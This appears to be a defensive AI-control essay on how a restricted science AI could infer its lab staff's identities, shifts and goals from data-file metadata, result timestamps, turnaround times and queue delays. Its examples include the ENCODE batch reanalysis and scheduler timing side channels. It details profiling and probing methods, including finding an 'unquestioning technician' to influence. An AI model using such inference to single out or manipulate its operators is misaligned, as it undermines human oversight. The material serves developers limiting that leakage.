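Nobody knows the exact probabilities in these formulas for a working laboratory, but developers can estimate the leak because they have the staff records that the AI lacks. Researchers have already applied machine learning to such estimates, for example in *Information Leakage Detection through Approximate Bayes-optimal Prediction* (2024). A basic version has four steps:

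1. Collect past results in exactly the form the AI would receive them, and attach the name of the technician who did each job.
2. Use the earlier months to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, to guess the technician.
3. Test the classifier on later months and convert its accuracy into bits.
4. Shuffle the names among the results at random, train and test again, and see how accurate the classifier is by luck alone.

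If the classifier learns to recognise only the shift, it will name the right technician 25% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a blind guess. This gives the correct min-entropy leakage, log₂(0.25/0.125) = 1 bit.

Accuracy is a poor guide to mutual information, however. Fano's inequality, a standard result, states that an observer who is wrong with probability *e* among *n* candidates has at most

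*h*(*e*) + *e* log₂(*n* − 1)

bits of uncertainty left, where *h*(*e*) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability *e*. With *e* = 0.75 and *n* = 8, up to 2.92 of the 3 bits could remain, so the accuracy guarantees a leak of only 0.08 bits. The true figure is 1 bit. Developers can recover it by counting which technicians the classifier confuses with which. It never confuses a day technician with an evening one, and the mutual information between its guesses and the real names comes to the full bit.

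The shuffled names show how much of the score is luck. With 400 test results, or two weeks' work, the accuracy on shuffled names would average 12.5% and typically vary by about 1.7 percentage points, so a score of 25% would be convincing but 14% would not. Random variation can also look like information. Even if the guesses had no connection to the names, an eight-by-eight table of guesses against names from 400 results would show about 0.09 bits of mutual information on average.

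Shuffling can mislead if technicians specialise. If one person does most of the enzyme work, the classifier can do well just by recognising enzyme jobs. The AI already knows which experiments it requested, so that clue did not leak from the returned data. Developers can separate specialisation from leakage by shuffling names only among jobs of the same kind, which preserves the specialisation and removes any other link between the person and the result.

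A high score on real names is good evidence of a leak, but a low one doesn't prove the data are safe, because a better classifier might find patterns this one missed. Tests of encryption hardware have the same problem. Standaert, Malkin and Yung proposed a framework that combines a measure of information with a measure of how often an attack succeeds. Backes and Köpf object that the success rate shows how effective the chosen attack is, but not necessarily what the best attack could achieve. Azouaoui, Bellizia and colleagues, in *A Systematic Appraisal of Side Channel Evaluation Strategies*, likewise argue that to judge a product's true security, evaluators must ask how close their attack was to optimal.

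Converting accuracy into bits also loses information, even when the classifier is as accurate as possible. In the turnaround example, 57% accuracy converts to about 0.013 bits, but the times carry about 0.02 bits. The difference arises because the guess alone doesn't record how early or late each result was. The classifier also uses only one result at a time, and past records contain only ordinary requests, not ones an AI might design to tell people apart. For all these reasons, the estimate is a lower bound, apart from sampling error.

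An upper bound has to come from the channel itself. In this example, the developers would know from the classifier that a timestamp reveals at least 1 bit about who did the job, and they would know that it reveals at most 3 bits because there are only eight technicians. More data and better classifiers could raise the lower bound, but failed attempts to identify the technician cannot reduce the upper bound, no matter how many there are.

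### Why the number of bits is not the amount of harm

Whether a leak matters depends on what someone could do with it. MIRI's post considers a data centre whose owner might secretly copy AI models past inspectors, and treats a hidden channel of a few thousand bits per second as tolerable. At 5,000 bits per second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years, but sending the 3 bits that identify a technician would take less than a millisecond.

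In the example of the unquestioning technician, knowing the shift gave the AI only 0.14 bits but doubled its chance of reaching the right person. A timestamp could carry far more information about an instrument's warm-up time without helping the AI influence anyone. The figures also assume an observer who already knows what kinds of people and habits to look for, whereas a restricted science AI would have to work that out from the data.

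One response is to use g-leakage, a measure that scores each possible guess by how much the observer would gain from it. The leakage is how far the observations raise the best expected score. *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (2020) uses machine learning to estimate this measure. Developers could give a high score to finding an unquestioning technician and none to working out the model of a centrifuge. But to choose the scores, they would have to predict what an AI would want to know about them.

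## What scientific data files record about how they were made

Choosing what to withhold from an AI starts with the files that contain the results. Most scientific file formats have fields for recording how the data was produced, because scientists need those details to repeat an experiment or trace a fault. Some of these fields name a person, while others only show which results are related, such as those from the same machine on the same day.

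Developers of a restricted science AI would delete the names, but the grouping fields, which look harmless, can still let the AI study individuals. To tell two similar technicians apart by their turnaround times, the AI has to link many results to the same person, and a field can provide that link without naming anybody.

### Fields that name people and fields that group results

DICOM, the standard format for medical images, has fields for the scanner operators' names, the time of the scan and the device's serial number. OME, a family of formats for microscope images, can store the experimenter's name and email address. NWB (Neurodata Without Borders), a format for recordings of brain activity, has a field for the experimenters' names and requires the session's start time. The names are optional in all three formats, so whether a file contains them depends on the laboratory's software and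 habits.

An audit trail is a log of who did what to a record, and when. The US regulation 21 CFR Part 11 requires such logs for many of the electronic records that drug and medical device companies must keep. The log must record the time of each entry, change or deletion, and a change must not hide the earlier value. An electronically signed record must also show the signer's printed name, the time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval.

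An audit trail would let an AI make some of the more revealing inferences about its operators, because it shows which readings a technician corrected and therefore what that technician found implausible. An AI can usually do its scientific work without one.

By contrast, FASTQ, the usual format for raw DNA and RNA sequences, has no field for a person's name or the time.

| Record | Can name a person | Gives a time | Groups results |
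|---|---|---|---|
| DICOM | Operators' names | Date and time of the scan | Device, series of images |
| OME | Experimenter | Date and time of the image | Microscope |
| NWB | Experimenters | Start of the session | Session, device |
| Part 11 audit trail | Whoever made or signed an entry | Every action | The record changed |
| FASTQ | No | No | Machine, run, flowcell, lane |

A sequencing machine reads short fragments of DNA on a flowcell, a glass slide divided into channels called lanes. To save money, laboratories often mix several samples in one lane, after tagging each sample's fragments with a short DNA barcode called an index. Illumina's *File Format*, a specification from a leading maker of these machines, gives each fragment's sequence four lines in the file. The first line is an identifier, such as this one from a sample of mouse pancreas:

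`@D4LHBFN1:276:C2HKJACXX:4:1101:3448:12374 1:N:0:AGTTCC`

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D4LHBFN1 | The sequencing machine |
| 276 | The number of the run on that machine |
| C2HKJACXX | The flowcell |
| 4 | The lane |
| 1101 | The tile, a small area of the lane |
| 3448:12374 | The position within the tile |
| 1 | The first of two readings of the fragment |
| N | The software did not filter this reading out |
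| 0 | The fragment is not a control |
| AGTTCC | The index that marks the sample |

The machine assigns the position without any human involvement. The machine, run, flowcell and lane depend on where and when somebody loaded the sample.

### How two geneticists reconstructed a laboratory's plan

The pancreas identifier comes from a dispute over how gene activity in mouse tissues compares with that in human tissues. In 2014, the Mouse ENCODE Consortium, a large project to catalogue the working parts of the mouse genome, published measurements of the activity of thousands of genes in 13 tissues from humans and the same 13 from mice. Earlier studies had found that a mouse liver resembles a human liver more than it resembles other mouse organs, but in the new data, samples tended to resemble others from the same species. If that were right, it would call into question how much doctors can learn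 about people from mice.

Gilad and Mizrahi-Man (2015), in *A reanalysis of mouse ENCODE comparative gene expression data*, looked for a technical explanation. The consortium's papers did not discuss how the staff had divided the samples among the machines. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man asked Shin Lin and colleagues, who wrote the more detailed of the two papers, for the file names, then downloaded the files and read the machine, run, flowcell and lane from the identifiers.

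They found five batches on four machines. Two batches contained only human samples, run in different lanes of one flowcell, and two contained only mouse samples, each run on a different machine. Each human batch covered nearly the same tissues as one of the mouse batches. Only the fifth batch contained both species, with two samples from each.

The mutual information between batch and species measures how serious this was. Half of the 26 samples were human, so learning the species of a randomly chosen sample provides 1 bit of information. Knowing the batch identifies the species of 22 samples and doesn't help with the other four, so on average it provides 22/26 of a bit, or about 0.85 bits. Nearly any difference between the species could therefore be a difference between batches.

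Gilad and Mizrahi-Man first reproduced the original result, using 14,744 pairs of corresponding genes. Principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation among samples, separated the samples mostly by species. Then they ran the data through ComBat, a program that estimates and removes differences between batches. Afterwards, the samples tended to group by tissue. None of the five largest patterns, which together made up 56% of the variation, separated the species. Only the sixth pattern, which made up 6%, did. Of the choices they made in their analysis, only the batch correction had a drastic effect.

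This doesn't prove that tissue matters more than species, and the paper calls the consortium's conclusions "unwarranted, not wrong". Two of the paper's reviewers, Michael Eisen and Rafael Irizarry, pointed out that when batch and species are so closely tied, removing one removes most of the other. Gilad agreed, and told Irizarry that batch correction was futile with such a design.

### The original authors' reply

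Michael Snyder, one of the original authors, was not convinced that the reanalysis affected his team's results, as Vence reported in *Week in Review*. He, Lin and four colleagues replied in the comments under the paper. They argued that the correction had erased a real difference between the species. They had prepared 22 of the samples together, and they cited another consortium's finding that preparation and indexes affect the data much more than the lane does. The four samples in the mixed batch came from a later round of preparation. If batches had caused the result, those four should have resembled one another, but they did not.

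Lin's team then sequenced 24 of the 26 samples again, this time without the choice of machine depending on the species, and reported that the samples still grouped by species. Gilad also analysed the new data but reached a different conclusion. He compared the positions of matching human and mouse tissues along the largest pattern of variation and found that their correlation had risen from 0.40 in the old data to 0.64 in the new. The original batches had therefore apparently distorted the results.

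New sequencing could not remove differences that arose earlier. The human tissues came from organ donors who had died, while the mice were ten-week-old littermates, and the staff had apparently handled the two sets of tissue differently. In *Meta-analysis of RNA-seq expression data across species, tissues and studies*, Sudmant, Alexis and Burge (2015) later examined the conflict between Lin's result and earlier work. They compared data from 11 species, including both rounds of Lin's sequencing, and found that samples grouped largely by tissue. That counts against the original claim, but neither side disputed the five batches.

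### What the identifiers revealed about people

Gilad and Mizrahi-Man had inferred a human decision. A mouse's RNA does not determine which lane it goes into, so somebody had assigned the samples to lanes mostly by species. The identifiers could not be used to work out who that was, or whether the person had thought about the consequences.

The authors explained part of the reason in their reply. For 10 of the 13 tissues, they had given the human and mouse samples the same index so that differences between indexes would not look like differences between species. But two samples with the same index can't share a lane, because nobody could tell their fragments apart afterwards, so this choice made it hard to mix the species. Since the index is also part of the identifier, a careful reader might have guessed this part of the reason without asking.

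A restricted science AI could identify the five batches with very little knowledge. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man consulted the manuals to learn what each part of the identifier meant, but an AI could group the files by the strings of characters they share without understanding those strings. It might then notice that the groups match species almost exactly and conclude that something outside the samples had sorted them. To infer that a person had planned the sorting, it would need some concept of a person or a plan.

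The AI would also have a good scientific reason to look at the batch information, because without it the AI could easily mistake an effect of the staff's working arrangements for a fact about mice. Developers who hide the batches may therefore protect the staff but cause wrong results, unless they design the experiments so that batches aren't correlated with anything the AI is studying.

Gilad and Mizrahi-Man may also have identified a mistake in a search command from a single number. Lin's team reported about 15,106 pairs of corresponding genes, while the reanalysis found 14,744. The source list has two columns that count how many genes each species has in a group, and a true pair has a 1 in both. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man found that a search that mistakenly accepts any number beginning with 1 in the last column returns 15,104. They offer this only as a possible explanation, but the result is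 just two below the published figure.

### Why deleting the fields is only a first step

Even if developers remove the identifier from every sequence before the AI sees it, the file's name may reveal some of the same information. According to Illumina's *FastQ Files*, the software builds the name from the sample's name, its number, the lane and a few other items. The number is the sample's position in the sample sheet, a list the laboratory supplies for the run. If staff fill in the list one tray at a time, samples from the same tray get neighbouring numbers. Renaming the files doesn't hide this grouping if the AI still receives them in their original order.

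Serial numbers can also reveal work the AI never requested. If the AI's results came from runs 276, 279 and 284 on one machine, that machine must have done six other runs in between. Deleting the machine's name would not hide this, because a steadily rising counter is easy to recognise.

Laboratories sometimes put information into fields meant for something else. ENCODE's *File summary for ENCFF001ZGM (fastq)* (2014), the public record for a mouse sequencing file, shows an identifier beginning with "DGM97JN1_121129_0267". The middle part looks like a date, 29 November 2012, although FASTQ has no field for dates. The same record names the head of the laboratory and the person who submitted the file. Developers who checked only the official list of FASTQ fields would miss both the date and the names.

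Even after all the metadata is removed, the measurements can show how staff handled the samples. Mick Watson, another reviewer of the mouse reanalysis, listed several signs in the data that the staff had extracted RNA from the two species in different ways. The human samples contained a lot of ribosomal RNA, which the preparation should have removed, and the number of sequences varied much more among the human samples than among the mouse samples. Someone without any identifiers could have used such signs to sort many of the samples by how the staff had treated them.

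The measurements can also reveal errors in the metadata. ENCODE's records listed human and mouse donors of opposite sex for 11 of the 13 tissues. Nicolas Robine of the New York Genome Center checked this by counting sequences from the Y chromosome and from *XIST*, a gene that is normally active only in females. He found that the donors' sexes differed for only seven tissues, and ENCODE corrected its records two days later. This example concerns donors rather than operators, and sex has an unusually clear biological signal. But it shows that deleting or falsifying a metadata field does not remove the same information from the data.

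Instruments also leave their own patterns in the data. In the imaginary laboratory, one instrument might round its readings to two decimal places while the others give three. If the same technician always uses that instrument, the rounding identifies that person's work as reliably as an operator code would.

Blanks can do the same. Suppose one of the eight technicians always leaves an optional field for the sample's volume blank, and the others always fill it in. Whether the field is blank reveals only about 0.54 bits, on average, about who did a job. But each blank reveals the full 3 bits, and the blanks link all of that technician's results to each other. Replacing the recorded volumes with random numbers would not help if the software skipped the empty cells. The developers would have to remove the whole column or fill in the blanks too.

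## Working hours and turnaround times

A laboratory sends each result at a particular time, however thoroughly developers clean the result itself. From enough of these times, an AI could infer when the laboratory opens and closes, which days the staff take off, and sometimes roughly how many people are at work. Researchers have made similar inferences from anonymous forums and programmers' records. Turnaround times published by hospital laboratories also show how strongly staff hours affect when results arrive.

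### From a list of times to a timetable

In the imaginary laboratory, suppose the day shift works from 7:00 to 15:00, the evening shift works from 15:00 to 23:00, and together they return 200 results a week. If the results include ordinary clock times, the AI can count how many fall in each hour of the day. Over a week, this histogram would show 12 or 13 results for each hour the laboratory is open and none overnight.

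If the developers remove the clock times, an AI in a live loop can still count its own computing steps, but it doesn't know how many steps make a day. Spectral analysis can find out by testing many possible cycle lengths. For each length *T*, the AI wraps the *n* completion times *t*ⱼ around a circle of circumference *T* and measures how much they bunch together:

*R*(*T*) = (1/*n*) |Σ exp(2π*i* *t*ⱼ/*T*)|.

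*R* is 1 if every result arrives at the same point in the cycle and near 0 if the results are spread evenly across it. Results that arrive evenly over 16 hours of a 24-hour day give about 0.41, while 200 random times would typically give about 0.06. One week is therefore enough to reveal the daily cycle, provided the computer runs at a steady speed. After a year, the AI could rule out a cycle of 23 hours 50 minutes, because an error of ten minutes a day adds up to two and a half cycles.

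The working week appears as a longer cycle, with no activity on two days in seven. If those two days fell at random each week, the chance of the first week's pair recurring in each of the next three weeks would be 1 in 9,261, because there are 21 ways to choose two days from seven.

Holidays are exceptions to this pattern. An AI that expects 40 results on a weekday will notice when there are none, but it couldn't tell from that day alone whether the cause was a holiday or a power cut. A second year of data would help, since most holidays, unlike power cuts, fall at about the same time each year.

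The AI could use change-point detection, which looks for the moment when a series starts to behave differently, to find out when the rota changed. A simple version splits the series at every possible point, fits a separate average to each side, and keeps the split with the smallest total squared error. Suppose one of the four evening technicians leaves and results per evening fall from 20 to 15. If the counts vary as much as random arrivals would, the AI needs about 13 evenings on each side of the change before the drop is three times its standard error. It could find the daily handover by lining up many days and looking for a jump in turnaround times around 15:00.

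The number of people at work is harder to estimate. By Little's law, a standard result about queues, the average number of jobs in progress equals the rate of completion multiplied by the average time each job takes. Suppose a technician can do at most five jobs in an eight-hour shift, or one every 1.6 hours, and the AI sends more requests than the laboratory can handle. If results come back at 2.5 per hour, an average of 2.5 × 1.6 = 4 jobs are in progress. This doesn't show that four technicians are at work, because one technician may look after several samples at once, and a sample that sits in an incubator overnight also counts as in progress. Even if capacity sometimes drops by exactly a quarter, as it would if one of four technicians were ill, the cause could be a broken instrument.

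Another approach is a mixture model, which treats the data as several overlapping groups and estimates the centre, width and size of each. It would easily separate same-day results from those that waited overnight, but individual technicians are much harder to separate. For the two technicians whose average turnaround times differed by 10 minutes, the combined results would have a standard deviation of about 30.4 minutes, barely more than the 30 minutes for either person alone. Two equal bell curves produce two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, which here would be an hour. An AI could probably work out the opening hours long before it could count the technicians this way.

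### Time zones and office hours

The best-tested inference of this kind is the time zone of an online crowd. In *Time-Zone Geolocation of Crowds in the Dark Web*, La Morgia, Mei and colleagues studied forums reachable only through software that hides users' locations. They profiled each forum's visitors as a group from the times of their posts, then compared that profile with those of people from known regions on ordinary websites to find a match. After checking the method on users whose origin they knew, they applied it to three anonymous forums.

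Della Negra, Cinelli and Samory (2026), in *Reddit's Globalization over Twenty Years*, ran a much larger test on Reddit. They tried to infer the time zones of 1,134 communities devoted to particular places from hourly activity alone. One method matched each community's activity histogram to those of communities in known locations. A simpler method assumed that activity is lowest at 4 a.m. local time. They also tried wavelet analysis, which tracks how a rhythm changes over time.

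| Method | Exact time zone | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Matching histograms | 74% | 0.48 hours |
| Lowest activity at 4 a.m. | 22% | 1.03 hours |
| Matching wavelet patterns | 55% | 1.61 hours |
| Steadiest wavelet rhythm at 4 a.m. | 39% | 2.16 hours |
| Weighted random guess | 13% | 4.63 hours |

The wavelet methods sometimes misidentified day as night and needed far more data than the histogram method, which worked well with a few thousand comments or less than a month of activity. The histogram method kept much of its accuracy with only 100 comments, and the imaginary laboratory returns that many results in two and a half days.

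The method locates the people who write a community's posts. It placed the community for Pyongyang on the wrong side of the world because foreigners write its posts. Its apparent error for Florence came from the researchers' mapping software, which had put the Italian city in South Carolina.

Activity times also can't distinguish between places in the same time zone, such as Denmark, Italy and Cameroon. Della Negra and colleagues don't claim to locate individuals, whose habits vary more than those of a crowd. The imaginary laboratory's silence is centred on 3:00, so the 4 a.m. rule would place it only one time zone off. But using the rule requires knowing that people sleep at night and how clocks differ around the world, and a restricted science AI would know neither.

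The timing of programmers' records can reveal a lot about the people within a group. In *Do Programmers Work at Night or During the Weekend?*, Claes, Mäntylä and colleagues (2018) examined over 700,000 commits (saved code changes) from 86 open-source projects and one Finnish company. For each project, they found the eight-hour period with the most weekday commits. The typical period began at 10:03. Activity also fell at weekends and around lunchtime, which the company confirmed was at 11:00. The company could not explain another dip at 14:00. The working days inferred from its chat logs and its commits started only 15 minutes apart.

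To compare individuals, the researchers calculated what share of each person's commits fell in each of the 168 hours of the week. They then used a clustering program to divide the 1,108 most active developers into three groups. Two groups, which together included 66% of the developers, kept office hours, one about an hour later than the other. The third worked mostly from noon to midnight, including on weekends. Timing also gave a clue about who was being paid. In a separate analysis of the Firefox web browser, 90% of the developers who kept most closely to office hours were employees of Mozilla, which develops the browser, compared with 50% of those who worked most outside office hours.

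A restricted science AI could not do this with the same data, because Claes and colleagues knew who had made each commit and the AI would not. Their estimates of office hours were also less reliable for projects whose members worked at all times of day. On average, only 60% of a project's commits fell within its busiest eight hours. The estimated starting time for Thunderbird, an email program, moved from 8:45 to 14:30 between the first and second halves of its history, although the share of work outside the busiest hours hardly changed. An AI that saw such a jump might wrongly conclude that the staff had a new timetable.

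### Forged times and keystrokes

Investigators use the same reasoning on malicious software. Windows programs usually record their compile time, when the author's computer turned the source code into a working program. If many programs come from the same group, their compile times may cluster within the hours of a working day, suggesting a time zone. O'Reilly's *Time Zone*, a chapter on internet forensics, describes activity times in general as a low-resolution clue, useful mainly for ruling out parts of the world.

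Compile times are easy to forge because the author can replace them with any value. Random values destroy the pattern. Adding the same number of hours to every time is subtler because it keeps the eight-hour day and five-day week but makes the group appear to be in another part of the world. Investigators can compare the recorded times with events the author doesn't control, such as the program's first appearance on a victim's computer. Laboratory staff could also change the completion times in their files, but to mislead an AI in a live loop they would have to change the actual delay.

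Timing can also reveal what a person is typing. *Timing Analysis of Keystrokes and Timing Attacks on SSH* (Song, Wagner and Tian, 2001) describes an attack on SSH, which lets people control a distant computer over an encrypted connection. SSH sent each keystroke in a separate packet as soon as the user pressed the key, so an eavesdropper could measure the gaps between keystrokes without breaking the encryption. Using these gaps made an exhaustive search for passwords 50 times faster, equivalent to gaining about 5.6 bits of information.

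A laboratory would reveal its staff's typing rhythms to the AI only if its software forwarded entries while people were still typing them. If staff upload each result as a whole, the AI receives only one timestamp per job.

### What hospital laboratories show

Medical laboratories measure turnaround times because doctors need results quickly. Their records show which parts of a delay come from the science and which from people. An AI's developers would also want to know this.

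In *Where is the delay?*, Bhardwaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) timed each stage of blood testing for 54 weekday samples and 28 Saturday samples at a veterinary college in Patna, India. The analyser took 8.4 minutes on average in both groups, but the average time from the end of analysis to the release of a signed report was 1,294 minutes for weekday samples and 2,726 for Saturday samples. The difference is within ten minutes of a full day, because the laboratory was closed on Sunday and staff usually released Saturday's reports on Monday. The sample is small, but an AI could detect the extra day from these averages without any knowledge of veterinary medicine.

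Automation doesn't necessarily remove this effect. *The Impact of Laboratory Automation on the Time to Urine Microbiological Results* (Kritikos, Prod'hom and colleagues, 2024) compared over 80,000 urine cultures from before and after a hospital in Lausanne, Switzerland, automated the work. Robots took over the incubation and photographed the plates, but staff still worked on the samples from 8:00 to 17:00 and read no new urine cultures at weekends. On weekdays, the median time to a final report fell slightly, from 24.3 to 23 hours, and most stages became less variable. For samples delayed by the weekend, the median fell from 69.7 to 66.8 hours. A plate prepared at noon on Friday and read at 8:00 on Monday takes 68 hours, so the weekend almost fully explains both figures.

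Weekends delay some tests more than others, even in the same place. *Point‐of‐care HIV maternal viral load and early infant diagnosis testing* reports on rapid HIV tests at South African maternity units. The median turnaround time for the infant test was 6.5 hours on weekdays and 33 hours at weekends. The median for the mothers' test, which measured the amount of virus, rose only from 3.2 to 4.9 hours. An AI that pooled turnaround times from the two tests could mistake a change in which tests it had ordered for a change in staffing.

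Comparing only medians can also miss much of the pattern. *Performance of T2Bacteria in relationship to blood cultures* covers 640 rapid tests for bacteria in blood, with a median turnaround time of 21 hours 10 minutes on weekdays and 23 hours 58 minutes at weekends. But the slowest quarter of weekend results took at least 39 and a half hours, compared with about 25 hours on weekdays. An AI looking for staff hours should therefore compare the whole range of delays.

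Turnaround time also varies with the hour of the request. *Delay in reviewing test results prolongs hospital length of stay* found that laboratories took an average of 10.1 hours for tests doctors ordered after 2 p.m. and 6.8 hours for those ordered earlier.

Slow replies do not always mean few staff. Challen, Tsaneva-Atanasova and colleagues, in *Factors influencing digital review of pathology test results in an inpatient setting*, analysed 1.77 million abnormal results from an English hospital. Doctors took twice as long to view results that appeared at midday as those that appeared at 6 a.m., and were more likely to miss midday results than overnight ones, although the team had expected slower viewing when fewer people were at work. During the morning, many doctors were using paper notes on their rounds and had limited access to a computer. The expected delay did appear at the end of the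 week, when results from Friday afternoon often waited until Monday.

### Telling people from machines

Many things other than staff hours can produce a cycle in the timing data, including some that would continue with no staff present. An AI that chooses its own requests could test for several of these causes.

| Possible cause | What the AI could check | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Incubation | Send the request an hour later | The result also comes an hour later |
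| Maintenance after a set number of runs | Send more requests | The interruption comes sooner |
| Daily changes in temperature | Compare weekdays with weekends | The cycle continues at weekends |
| Courier deliveries | Send unrelated requests | Their results arrive together |
| An automatic overnight run | Compare exact starting times | They hardly vary |

Of all natural patterns, the daily temperature cycle most resembles a working day. *Identify from which continent people connect from* (2023), a discussion among developers of the anonymity network Tor, quotes an earlier proposal to locate a computer from small changes in the speed of its clock. These changes would reveal the warmest part of the day, and so the local time, without any human activity. The proposal also suggests that national holidays and the start of daylight saving time might be evident. Both distinguish human schedules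 from the temperature cycle. For example, when clocks go forward, staff arrive an hour earlier by a clock that hasn't been changed, but the warmest part of the day stays the same.

Lausanne's timetable shows how an AI could separate incubation time from opening hours. The robots photographed each plate after 18 hours, and staff could look at the photographs from 8:00 the next morning. In the simplest case, a plate that started at 10:00 was ready at 4:00 and waited four hours for staff. One that started at noon waited two hours, and one that started at 14:00 or later didn't wait. If the AI plotted turnaround time against starting time, it would see a falling line that became flat at 14:00. It could read the incubation time from the flat part and add it to 14:00 to get the hour when staff arrive. Real records are messier, since Kritikos and colleagues found longer delays for samples that came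 in very early or very late in the day.

Couriers are harder to classify because they are people too, and a burst of results may have nothing to do with transport. *Therapeutic turnaround times for common laboratory tests in a tertiary hospital* found that moving blood samples took only about 10 minutes at a Kenyan hospital, while printing, sorting and sending out the results took 8.3 of the 20.3 hours for an average blood-cell test. Irregular delays are also ambiguous. *Prolonged Turnaround Time of the Hematology Laboratory and Related Factors*, a study from Ethiopia, lists both staff who fell behind and clotted samples among the causes of late results, and an unstable electricity supply as a suspected cause.

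Exact regularity is a better sign of a machine. Silverman (2001) pointed out in *keystroke timing attack* that dummy packets sent at fixed intervals produce a tall spike in a spectral analysis, so an eavesdropper can easily filter them out. People are less punctual. If staff start a task within about 10 minutes of the planned time, the daily cycle remains almost perfectly clear, but any pattern that repeats every 20 minutes nearly disappears. An automatic system that starts at exactly 8:00 would preserve both patterns. This test fails if a programmer adds random variation to the machine's schedule, or if a person starts work when an alarm rings.

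The main difficulty is that people also decide when machines run. An instrument programmed to stop at weekends, observe public holidays and follow daylight saving time would pass most tests for human activity. Its schedule would still reveal the organization's working week, even if nobody was in the building. Evidence of an actual person has to come from less predictable events, such as a late start, a long lunch or a week of illness, and these are the hardest to distinguish from ordinary equipment faults.

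The lack of a daily or weekly cycle doesn't prove that there are no people either. Claes and colleagues cite a study of paper downloads that found scientists work 60–70% as much at weekends as during the week, so a research laboratory might have only a shallow weekly cycle. *Using laboratory data to categorise CD4 laboratory turn-around-time performance* covers South African laboratories that count immune cells for HIV care. The 48 laboratories that performed well tested samples and reviewed the results around the clock. Two others also tested all night, but people there reviewed very few results between midnight and 6:00.

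If those two laboratories gave an AI only the time of each test, it would see that the instruments ran day and night. If they gave it only the time of each review, it would see that reviews stopped overnight. With both times, it could calculate how long each result waited for a person to review it.

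## Queue delays and priorities as evidence of an organization's goals

The delays that reveal a laboratory's opening hours are also evidence about the work done there, because an AI's requests often have to wait behind other customers' requests. If the staff regularly process one kind of request before another, the AI can also try to infer the reason. The developers may care more about hiding this reason than the rota, because the reason may reveal the organization's goals.

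### Estimating work the AI cannot see

Suppose a laboratory has one instrument, which handles one job at a time in order of arrival. Jobs arrive at random and take an hour on average, but their lengths vary widely (in the standard model, they follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution). If the instrument is busy for a fraction *ρ* of the time, the average wait before a job starts is

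*W* = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) hours.

Jobs wait an hour on average for an instrument that is busy 50% of the time, and four hours for one that is busy 80% of the time. The wait grows quickly because a busy instrument has little spare time to clear the backlog after several jobs arrive together.

The AI can measure the growth of a project that nobody told it about by rearranging the formula to *ρ* = *W*/(1 + *W*), which gives the fraction of time the instrument is busy. Suppose the AI's own requests occupy the instrument 30% of the time. If the average wait is one hour, the instrument is busy 50% of the time, so other people's jobs take up 20%. If the average wait rises to four hours while the AI's own requests stay the same, the instrument is busy 80% of the time, so other people's jobs take up 50%.

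| Time the instrument is busy | Average wait, jobs of varying length | Average wait, jobs of exactly one hour | Jobs that start at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | 0.5 hours | 50% |
| 80% | 4 hours | 2 hours | 20% |
| 90% | 9 hours | 4.5 hours | 10% |
| 95% | 19 hours | 9.5 hours | 5% |

The estimate depends on how much job lengths vary. If every job took exactly an hour, an average wait of one hour would mean that the instrument was busy 67% of the time instead of 50%. An AI that knows how long its own jobs run could avoid this problem by measuring the share that start immediately, which is 1 − *ρ* however much the lengths vary.

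Individual waits vary so much that the AI would also need about 27 requests at each level of activity before the difference between average waits of one hour and four hours was three times its standard error. Those requests would have to be well spaced, because two sent close together join almost the same queue. At 40 requests a day, the imaginary laboratory could supply enough data within a few weeks, but its several technicians and instruments would make the formula more complicated.

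### Probing a shared queue

An average wait shows only how busy other people are overall. In *Mitigating Timing Side Channel in Shared Schedulers* (2013), Kadloor, Kiyavash and Venkitasubramaniam asked whether an attacker could reconstruct when another user's jobs arrived. In their model, Bob, the attacker, shares a processor with Alice. He can't see her jobs, but he chooses the timing and size of his own and knows how long each one took.

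If the processor serves jobs in order of arrival, Bob can learn Alice's pattern exactly. He sends tiny jobs at intervals shorter than the time one of Alice's jobs takes. If a tiny job goes straight through, Alice has sent nothing since the previous one. Otherwise, the length of the delay shows how many jobs she has sent. The tiny jobs use so little processor time that they don't noticeably slow the system.

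Kadloor and colleagues based the problem on a real attack on home internet routers. The attacker sends small test messages, called pings, to the victim's router at regular intervals and times the replies. The replies slow down whenever the victim downloads a lot of data, because the pings and the downloads wait in the same queue. *An Information Theoretic Study of Timing Side Channels in Two-user Schedulers* (Gong, Kiyavash and Venkitasubramaniam, 2013) plots the download traffic and the ping delays for pings sent every 10 milliseconds, and the delays clearly follow the downloads. An attacker can analyze such a pattern further to work out which web page the victim is reading.

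The inference also works without tiny jobs. Gong and colleagues assume that all jobs are the same size, as they might be in a laboratory that runs standard tests. Suppose every job takes an hour. The AI sends a request with three jobs ahead of it, and four hours later sends another with five ahead of it. It can work out both numbers afterwards from how long each request waited. The instrument finished four jobs between the two requests, and one of the jobs that joined the queue was the AI's own first request. Other people must therefore have added 5 − 3 + 4 − 1 = 5 jobs.

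This calculation fails if the queue empties. If neither request had anything ahead of it, other people could have sent zero to three jobs between the two. The attacker in Gong and colleagues' model therefore sends extra jobs just to keep the queue from emptying.

How much the attacker learns depends on the rule for choosing the next job. *Quantifying the Information Leakage in Timing Side Channels in Deterministic Work-Conserving Schedulers* (Gong and Kiyavash, 2014) measures the leak as the mutual information between one user's arrivals and everything the attacker sees. In its model, time is divided into equal slots, each job takes one slot, and the user sends a job in each slot with a fixed probability.

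| Rule | Who goes next | Share of the user's pattern that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Longest queue first | Whoever has more jobs waiting | All of it |
| First come, first served | Whoever arrived first | Nearly all if the user sends few jobs |
| Round robin | The two take turns | Nearly all if the user sends few jobs |
| Flexible time slots | The owner of the slot, or the other if the owner has no jobs | About half if the user sends few jobs |
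| Fixed time slots | Only the owner of the slot | None |

Serving the longest queue first is the worst of these rules. An attacker who always keeps exactly one job waiting loses a slot whenever, and only when, the user sends a job, so the delays show when each of the user's jobs arrived. Serving jobs in order of arrival hides a little more as the user gets busier. If the user sends a job in half of the slots, the attacker can probe only every other slot without overloading the server. The attacker then knows how many jobs arrived in each pair of slots, but if only one arrived, the attacker doesn't know in which slot. Gong and Kiyavash's formula gives a leak of 75% in this case.

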